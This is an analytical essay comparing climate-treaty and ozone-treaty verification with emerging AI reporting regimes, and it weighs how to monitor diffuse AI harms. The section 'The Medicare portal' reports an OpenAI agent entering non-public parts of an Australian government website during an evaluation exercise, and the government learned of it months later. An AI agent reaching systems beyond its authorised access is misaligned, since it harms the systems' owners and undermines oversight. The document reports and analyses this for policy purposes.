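The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump started a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The American targets of 2021 and 2024 lapsed with it.

In October 2026 the UN added up the targets of 154 countries, which produce 71 percent of global emissions. According to an Agence France-Presse article carried by Muser Press, the targets would cut emissions by 6 percent from 2019 levels by 2035. Scientists think it would take a cut of about 60 percent to keep warming to 1.5°C and 37 percent to keep it below 2°C. A year earlier the UN had estimated a 10 percent cut, but that estimate still included the United States, and the UN had to guess at many missing targets.

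The American exit is a clear case of free-riding, whatever the government's reasons. Other countries' cuts still protect Americans from some warming, but the United States no longer promises any cuts of its own. It broke no rule by leaving, since the treaty lets any party leave on a year's notice. It also hid nothing, so even the strictest inspections would not have helped. The other parties had no agreed penalty to impose, and one would have been of limited use against a country that could escape it by leaving.

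No other party had followed by July 2026, when the committee counted 194. That is better than some people feared, but a government that can choose its own target gives up very little by staying in, so the number of members is weak evidence of how much they are willing to do.

### Better promises, similar payments

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016) by having small groups of students play a game for real money. Players could keep their money or contribute it toward avoiding a shared loss, which represented dangerous climate change. Contributions helped everyone in the group, but each player had a reason to let the others pay.

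Barrett and Dannenberg compared groups of players who could review one another with groups who could not. Every group first set a collective target. The players then made non-binding pledges of individual amounts and finally decided what to contribute. In the groups with a review, players could express approval or disapproval of one another, but a bad review carried no financial penalty.

Review changed the targets that groups set and the pledges that players made, evidently because players cared how their promises looked to the others. But review had no significant effect on how much they contributed.

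The result is especially hard to reconcile with the detection premise, because participants in the laboratory game continued to free-ride even though the experimenters could see every contribution.

Students who play for an hour are a poor model of governments in other ways. They have no voters, courts or newspapers at home to take up a bad review, and human rights reporting seems to work through these groups. Governments also report every two years for decades, and may care more about a lasting reputation. The experiment therefore shows that disapproval from the other players is weak on its own, when ignoring it has no other consequences. It can't show what happens when an environment minister can use a review to argue against a finance minister.

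### Unable or unwilling

Long before the Paris Agreement, Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes set out in *On Compliance* (1993) what became known as the managerial view of why states break treaties. They thought states generally try to keep the treaties they sign, because states help to write them and find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep recalculating whether to comply. When states fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money, staff or control to do what it promised, or economic changes take longer than the treaty allowed. Sanctions do little about these problems, but reporting, advice, money and patient discussion can help with all of them.

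The Paris committee's files contain much support for this view. Parties that missed deadlines cited shortages of trained staff, missing data, uncooperative ministries, changes of government and armed conflict. Some had no working system for counting their emissions. The text is also unclear. Committee members could not agree on what makes a target "successive". Some thought a new target must run to a later date than the old one, while others thought it could go further in some other way.

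George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the managerial view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but suspected this was because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country that would have cut its emissions by 10 percent anyway promises 10 percent, it complies fully without changing what it does. If it promises 30 percent and cuts 20, it breaks its promise despite cutting twice as much as it otherwise would have.

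Downs and his colleagues also argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. The more a treaty requires of states, the more each gains by breaking it while the others comply, so the penalty must also increase. Coe and Vaynman's arms control model applies the same reasoning to monitoring, which must increase as the gain from cheating grows.

The Kyoto Protocol fits the argument well. Every country that stayed in for the whole first period, from 2008 to 2012, eventually complied with its target, some by buying credits. Several former communist countries met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s. Russia, for instance, had promised only to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they were already about a third below it.

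Canada had a binding target under Kyoto to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above it. Kyoto's penalty required a country that emitted too much to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent of that excess. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, before the penalty could apply. A follower of the Chayeses can say that the threat of punishment drove Canada to leave. Downs and his colleagues could answer that a country can ignore a penalty that consists of a tougher target it has not yet accepted.

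The Paris Agreement contains an even clearer example of easy compliance. In July 2025 the committee found that all 195 parties had "maintained" a target, as the agreement requires, because each had a current one on the public register. Yet the policies in place that year were projected to lead to 2.8°C of warming.

The managerial view explains the late reports fairly well, particularly those from poor countries. It explains weak targets from rich countries much less well, since they have the staff and the data and can read the stocktake. Advice and training may help countries report on time, but are unlikely to persuade rich ones to pay for deeper cuts.

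### Finding a leak from orbit

Outsiders can check some of what a government reports without entering its country. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so a satellite that measures sunlight reflected from the ground can detect where the air contains more methane than the air around it. Analysts estimate how fast a source is leaking by taking the estimated mass of extra methane in its plume, multiplying it by the wind speed and dividing by the plume's length. If a plume 3 kilometres long holds a tonne of extra methane and the wind blows at 3 metres a second, the source is leaking about a kilogram a second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour.

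UNEP runs a service that uses satellite data to warn governments and companies about large gas leaks. In Algeria, engineers repaired a leak at an oil field in 2023 after UNEP contacted the government. Old satellite images suggested that the leak had been going on since at least 1999. But only about 1 percent of UNEP's warnings got a reply in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. Iklé's question about what happens after detection, which he raised about missiles, also applies to these leaks.

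Satellites are much better at finding a broken pipe than at measuring a country's total methane emissions. Cloud and darkness block their view, they miss small leaks, and the methane from cattle and rice fields is too spread out to form a plume. Satellites can show that a government is wrong to report no large leaks, but they can't yet replace its emissions inventory.

### The gas that should have been disappearing

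The best case of outsiders catching a treaty violation by measuring the air involves the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Under the protocol, governments agreed to stop making CFC-11, an artificial gas that destroys ozone and that factories once used to make insulating foam. Production was to end in rich countries by 1996 and everywhere by 2010. Governments reported to the treaty's secretariat that production had fallen almost to zero.

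Scientists can check this because CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate. In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes and loses 2 percent a year, the total should fall by 110,000 tonnes in a year. If it falls by only 55,000 tonnes, another 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Some of that leaks from old refrigerators and foam, but those leaks should shrink over time.

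In May 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been declining about half as fast since 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, and that someone was probably making the gas again. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated on the ground and within two months reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and wind models, to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

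China's government said it would not tolerate the trade. It inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops and promised its own monitoring stations, but the quantities its inspectors found were far too small to explain the measurements. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 showed that emissions had dropped sharply. By 2019, global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise, and most of the increase in China's emissions had been reversed.

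The instruments revealed the violation without anyone needing a right to inspect Chinese factories, and they later confirmed that it had stopped. But it took five years from the start of the rise to the first paper, and the instruments covered the world unevenly. The stations in Korea and Japan happened to be downwind of eastern China, and scientists never traced much of the remaining increase to any country.

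The response was probably so effective because the Chinese government had little to gain from the cheating. Small firms were saving money on foam, and the central government had accepted international funds to shut CFC production down. The treaty also restricts trade in these substances with countries outside it. Both sides of the compliance debate can therefore cite the case, one as evidence that money and technical help work and the other as evidence that the threat of trade restrictions does. A violation that a government had ordered for a purpose it valued would have been harder to stop.

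CFC-11 is also unusually easy to police. It has no natural source, and the permitted amount of new production was practically zero, so any unexplained rise was suspicious. Carbon dioxide is harder to police. Instruments measure the global total very accurately, but forests, soils and oceans exchange far more of it with the air each year than people emit, which hides much of what any one country emits. Outsiders therefore depend more on fuel statistics, which can be wrong. In 2015, China raised its figure for 2012 coal use by some 600 million tonnes, or about 17 percent.

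Anyone with the right instruments can measure the greenhouse gases in the air, whatever countries report. The Paris Agreement's softer promises, such as helping poor countries prepare for floods, leave no such physical trace. A promise to preserve people's control over decisions made with AI would not leave one either, so reviewers would have to judge it from indirect indicators.

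## Reporting and review of AI so far

Most international arrangements on AI already rely on reports. Companies write many of these reports because they know far more about the most advanced models than governments do. Most of this reporting is voluntary. Five arrangements matter most.

| Arrangement | Who reports | On what | Who reads it | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | How they manage the risks of advanced AI | Anyone, since the answers are public | Nothing formal |
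| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments that have joined | How they carry out the convention | The other parties | Discussion, perhaps recommendations |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Their safety frameworks and how they apply them | The public, and governments in more detail | Criticism |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Independent scientists | The state of the evidence on AI | All UN members | Not applicable, since the panel does not assess individual countries |
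| US-China incident channel | Either government | Serious AI incidents | The other government | Not settled |

### Questionnaires, a convention and a panel

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, in talks known as the Hiroshima Process. The code asks developers to take 11 kinds of action, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire on how developers were applying the code, and 20 organisations answered in the first round that spring. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, several large Japanese companies and a private school in South Korea, but no major Chinese developer.

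The OECD publishes AI developers' answers to its questionnaire without checking whether they are true. Its reviews of foreign bribery are much tougher, because experts visit each country to check. Readers can still compare one developer's vague paragraph on security with a rival's detailed one, because all developers answer the same questions. The main weakness is that a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

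The Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise that the use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people whose rights it seriously affects will have a way to complain. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations and hold public hearings. The convention does not create a committee of independent experts like the one that reviews reports on torture, and it gives outsiders no right to visit or to bring individual complaints.

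The convention also lets parties leave much out of their reports. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each party can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore describe its public offices accurately and say little about the companies that build AI models.

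The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025, so no party's first report can be due before 2028.

The United Nations has chosen shared evidence over national reports. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI each year, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss the results. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

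Like the Paris Agreement's stocktake, the UN process does not single out any country. It could still make later reviews more useful, because a scientific panel is a good place to work out common measures of risk. If governments measure risks in different ways, nobody can compare their reports.

### Marking the companies' homework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety commitments, and four more joined later. They came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

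METR, which tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. By that count, eight of the 20 signatories had not kept their promise to publish one, which anyone could check on their websites.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies could have improved a lot by adopting one another's practices, since a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make the company stop development.

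In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and scored what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The average was only 17 percent for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

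Both studies graded companies on their published documents. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it published nothing on the subject, and a good framework would earn a high score even if the company's engineers ignored it. This matters most for security, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot tell what companies do than that companies do little.

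Criticism is the main penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, and it has been mild. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its word. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone while rivals carried on would not make the world safer. This argument applies the reciprocity premise to competing companies.

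Since the Seoul summit, some of these promises have become law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Violations, including false statements in a framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million each, which is small for companies that spend billions on computing.

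### Safety without a bargain

None of these arrangements commits the United States and China to much on advanced models, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that a binding agreement is possible at present. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Each country would make the most important decisions domestically, and contact between them would help both make better ones.

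One of the two purposes of the contact would be to exchange methods, particularly tests for dangerous abilities such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. American researchers have more experience with such tests, while Chinese regulators have more experience with legally required registration and testing of models. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so Sheehan would choose carefully what to share. He thinks a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

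The other purpose is for each side to learn what the other does about safety. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe their Chinese counterparts when they say they take a risk "very seriously", but he thinks a long technical conversation usually reveals whether people have thought hard about a problem. This builds confidence that the other side understands the risks, but Americans would still have to judge its intentions from its interests.

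Most of the argument for verification does not apply to Sheehan's proposal, because it sets no limits that anyone could break. He also opposes letting China trade safety measures for looser American controls on chip exports, since a government that adopts a measure only as a concession will probably carry it out badly.

An obvious objection is that the two countries would still be racing, so both governments could fully understand a risk and still take it. As with cutting emissions, a country would bear the full cost of a safeguard while much of the benefit went to others, so self-interest alone might not justify it. A government would be even less willing to adopt the safeguard if it also delayed a model by three months and the government expected its rival to use the time to get ahead.

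Companies face similar pressure. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, notes that AI labs compete fiercely within and between the two countries. It thinks important groups may not engage with proposals to slow development until at least one of the governments treats the idea as a real possibility. Like Sheehan, it relies on mutual self-interest instead of trust, but it wants governments to send a signal about the pace of development, which parallel safety work does not require.

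How much the objection matters depends on why the countries are racing. Better information would reduce the pressure to race if each country wrongly believes that the other has abandoned safety, but it would confirm their beliefs if each is right that the other will release the strongest model it can. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. He treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

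Finding the right people to talk is also a practical difficulty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The American body that knows most about testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. Security agencies have more power but less experience with models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. China has no evaluator with clear authority.

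The two governments held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks did not continue after the American president changed. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of participants, who were generalist diplomats and White House officials without the technical knowledge or the authority over advanced models. The change of president was surely enough to end many such projects, however well staffed. But expertise still matters for Sheehan's proposal, because a generalist will struggle to tell whether a foreign engineer's account of a safety test is serious or merely well rehearsed.

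### A channel for incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. At their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi added a channel for AI incidents and scheduled another round of talks for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

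The announcements are also very short. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public document specified who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what either should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

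玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued for firmer rules. It said the November talks between China and the US should settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for a side that failed to report. Neither government's announcement mentions such consequences.

Without such rules, silence on the channel is hard to interpret. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident in any quarter, and its government reports half of them. After a quarter with no alert, the chance that there was an incident is still about 11 percent. If the government reports nine out of ten, the chance falls to about 2 percent. The channel therefore reassures each side only if it already trusts the other to report, and neither side can check.

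A channel also works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest building the habit of talking before a crisis, through regular meetings with a narrow scope. Their model is an existing forum where the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterwards. The review, which a hotline alone lacks, would let the side that received a warning ask why it came late or left things out.

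Expectations for November were fairly high. On the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

The public results were thin. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), reports that Xi asked for better coordination on AI security risks but does not mention the incident channel. Bessent returned with the loosely worded understanding on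 military AI and no published rules for alerts. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next round of the dialogue was set for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

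### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *EconoTimes* reports that OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had found no evidence the agent reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. According to *Information Age*, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

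None of the existing arrangements would clearly have brought the news to Canberra sooner:

- The Hiroshima questionnaire asks how a company handles incidents in general, not for an alert about each one.
- The US-China channel connects two governments, neither of them Australia's.
- California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but to a state office, and the definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.
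- Australia's own law on data breaches puts the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which in this case did not know about the breach, and applies only to personal information.

Rules about released models might have missed it too, because the agent was still in training or testing.

It would be easy to write a better duty, one that requires a company whose AI system enters someone else's computer without permission to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours of discovering it, list what the system reached and keep the records. Australia could then have closed the security gap in June or July, searched its logs while they were fresh, checked whether anybody else had used the same way in, and warned other agencies with similar websites.

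How much time a 72-hour deadline would have saved depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. If its staff knew within days, the warning would have come more than two months earlier. If they discovered it in late August while reviewing old records, the deadline would have saved only a week or two, and a duty to monitor agents during training would have helped more. Companies would also have to classify events honestly, because an engineer could describe the same event as a breach or as an agent that followed an unusual link, and only the first description would start the 72-hour period.

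Even with a prompt and honest report, Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI for much of what it knew about the breach. The website's logs could show which pages the agent requested, but not what it was trying to do, whether other agents in the same exercise had tried other governments' systems, or whether OpenAI's machines still held copies of the data. A statement that there is "no evidence" of access to patients' records also means more after a thorough search, and outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly OpenAI searched. Answering these questions would require access to the company's records and probably the ability to rerun the agent. Sensors on OpenAI's chips would not help much, because a breach like this one would look like ordinary training.

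Aviation has a precedent for this kind of access. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives and are expected to provide information. This help covers only the accident and gives foreign investigators no general right to inspect aircraft factories, which limits what they learn about anything else.

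A similar rule for AI would let Australian investigators examine the records of one training exercise at OpenAI with American officials present. If OpenAI objected that the records revealed its methods, the two governments could agree to have a neutral expert read them. But a right to examine known incidents would not help investigators find unreported ones, and AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. The Australian government did not notice the breach of its own website for three months.

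## Whether diffuse AI risks need verifiable limits

The breach of the Medicare website happened on a particular server at a particular time, and investigators could reconstruct at least part of it. Diffuse risks leave investigators much less evidence, because they build up from many uses of AI that are each small or lawful. Researchers have described these risks in three main ways, and each implies that governments should watch for something different.

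### Three accounts of slow harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. They added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that harm follows even if everyone uses it as intended. European railways may have helped cause the First World War in this way, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this mattered.

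Existing incentives can also make a technology more dangerous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a risk as structural when changing one person's behaviour would not reduce it much, because others face the same pressures.

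Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her scenario for 2040, years of fake news, surveillance, hacking and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, and governments that might once have coped can't work together. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

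*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any collapse. People influence society deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because the economy, culture and the state need them. Governments funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments funded by taxing them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxing AI companies. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in others, for example if companies used the money they earned from automation to lobby against regulating it.

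Structural risk is a kind of cause that can lead to a sudden nuclear war or a slow loss of privacy, while Kasirzadeh's account and gradual disempowerment describe outcomes. A government worried about Kasirzadeh's outcome would look for signs of fragility, such as power grids and banks that depend on the same AI system. Under gradual disempowerment, growth could be fast and crime low while people lost influence, so the usual statistics would be falsely reassuring.

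Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for sudden AI catastrophes, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She does not specify how much disruption would be dangerous, which those bodies would need to know first.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. People in their scenarios mostly stand by, whereas English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's job protections and social security, for instance, might absorb shocks that would cause more conflict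 in the United States.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable or would happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments with advanced AI could stop protests before they start. People also need to notice a loss before they can organise against it, which is an argument for measuring it and publishing the results.

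Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that everybody would lose power, because even if nobody earned wages, some people would own the companies, and governments could tax AI income at more than 50 percent. He thinks the larger dangers are that a few people end up with nearly all the power, or that AI systems do not do what people want. He guesses that either is about ten times more likely than well-behaved AI disempowering all of humanity.

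Davidson may be right about the elite, but most people would lose influence in his scenario too. They would also depend on the state more than they do now, because people whose only income is a government payment could not earn a wage if they lost it, as a worker who loses a pension still can.

His other objection, which bears more directly on treaties, is that the harm is slow, so governments can understand it as it appears and respond better later than they could today. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up authority. Which view is right depends on how early anyone can measure the loss of control.

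### Three promises and what an inspector would add

The draft commitments below are deliberately modest. Each covers a small part of the broad promise to protect human agency.

| Risk | Draft commitment | What others could observe | Who could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's dependence on companion chatbots | Stop companies from designing chatbots that discourage children from ending a conversation, and publish yearly figures on children's use | Hours of use, the chatbot's replies when a child says goodbye, children's sleep and friendships | Companies, schools, health services, researchers |
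| Fewer entry-level jobs | Publish yearly figures on young people's hiring by occupation, and pay for training or first jobs where AI is closing off ways into work | Payrolls, job adverts, companies' use of AI | Statistical offices, tax authorities, unions |
| Handing public decisions to AI | Give anyone who loses a benefit through an AI-assisted decision an appeal to an official with power to reverse it, and publish how often officials overrule the AI | Laws, appeals, rates of overruling, time spent on each case | Agencies, auditors, courts, campaign groups |

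**Companion chatbots.** An inspector at a chatbot company could find records the company would rather not publish, such as an experiment in which a warmer tone kept 14-year-olds talking ten minutes longer each night. But a national regulator with the right powers could demand the same records. Researchers can check the rule about goodbyes without access to the company, by opening test accounts and posing as children.

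None of this would show whether a child is dependent. A girl who talks to a chatbot for two hours a night may be lonely because of the chatbot, or may use it because she was already lonely, and the company's logs would look the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers could delay a feature for some randomly chosen families and follow both groups for a year. They would also have to decide what counts as harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, distinguishes disempowerment from deference to the chatbot, which is not necessarily a problem.

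The records alone could also mislead. Suppose an inspector finds hidden instructions for a chatbot to argue against its users' views on some policy whenever the subject comes up. The inspector still couldn't tell from the instructions whether the chatbot had changed anybody's mind.

A chatbot that argues openly might persuade far more people than one designed to manipulate them. Finding a manipulative design therefore doesn't show how much it influences people. Measuring that would require comparing people who used the chatbot with similar people who did not.

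Small effects are also hard to measure, even though they can matter when millions of people use a product. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in answers to a yes-or-no question, assuming opinion is evenly split and they use the usual statistical test.

Researchers still disagree about AI's effect on entry-level jobs, even though the records are unusually good. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll data covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their headline finding is that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than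 if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

Several details suggest that AI is a cause. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, it is concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting workers, and experienced workers show nothing comparable. But some of the divergence started before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and national surveys show a smaller one. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet had already argued that AI was a flawed explanation for the results in an earlier version.

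Other countries' figures add to the disagreement:

- INSEE (2026), France's statistical office, found signs of a two-year downturn in employment in the most exposed sectors, especially computer programming, and thought it likely to affect young people entering work.
- A Banque de France (2026) note from May found that manufacturing and service companies in the euro area that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth.
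- Studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, according to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, though young people's employment appears to be slowing.
- An Irish government report, according to Gizmodo, found that companies had adjusted mainly through hiring and not by displacing existing staff.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can stop recruiting graduates while keeping its staff and expecting to grow. But the French Treasury's caution is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring.

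A foreign inspector would add very little, because governments already hold payroll and tax records and an office visit would not reveal the hires a company decided not to make. Managers might explain their decisions in private, but their accounts are unreliable. DG Trésor notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. With data like the American figures, one government could honestly report a 19 percent shortfall, another an 11 percent fall, and a third no proven effect of AI.

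Inspection would help most with public decisions, although the rate at which officials overrule an AI system is nearly useless by itself. Suppose a system recommends decisions on 10,000 benefit claims and gets 400 wrong, and officials overrule it 200 times. Careful officials might catch 200 of the mistakes, while officials who overrule at random to appear diligent would catch about eight. The agency would report the same 2 percent overrule rate in both cases.

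An auditor could tell these offices apart by adding 100 fictional claims with wrong recommendations. The careful officials would catch about 50 and the others about two, and no real applicant would lose money. A foreign inspector could run this test if the government might otherwise warn its officials or invent the results. But officials will probably pay more attention during an inspector's visit, so an independent national auditor who tests them all year would usually learn more.

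The test cannot cover everything that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They fear that politicians will increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as one rough indicator of whether people can still follow what their governments do, though a law can be complicated for good reasons.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but accepts that assessing it involves judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. One country might let anyone appeal against a decision but have AI draft every law, while another has its parliament draft the laws but allows no appeals. Inspectors with full access to both governments could still disagree about which has preserved more human agency.

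### The five premises again

**Reciprocity** doesn't apply to the promise about children. A country benefits when its children sleep better, whatever its rivals do, so it should keep the promise even if it doesn't trust them. The same is true of appeals against refused benefits. For jobs, whether reciprocity matters depends on the policy. A country can benefit from paying for apprenticeships even if others don't, but forcing companies to keep junior staff whom AI could replace would raise their costs relative to those of foreign competitors.

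**Temptation** is strong, but people mostly act on it openly. A bank that stops hiring trainees breaks no law and may boast about it to investors. Chatbot companies do have reason to keep their research on children secret, since it could be used against them in court, but they would hide it from their own regulators as much as from foreign governments.

The **detection** argument is partly right, since other governments may well find out too late. Growth in young Americans' employment began to lag behind that of older workers in early 2023, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues first documented the link with exposure to AI in August 2025. But the delay arose because researchers needed time to gather and interpret the records, not because employers were hiding anything. Common definitions and faster statistics would shorten that delay more than inspections would.

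**Response** is the hardest premise to satisfy. Few governments would impose sanctions over another country's youth unemployment, so pressure would have to come from parents, unions, courts and voters, much as it does in human rights. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the people who should act on a bad report would lose influence as the reports got worse, which is a serious difficulty for reporting and review. Inspectors would not solve it, since they also need someone to act on their findings. This difficulty is a reason to start reviews early and to write consequences into national law while voters and judges can still insist on them.

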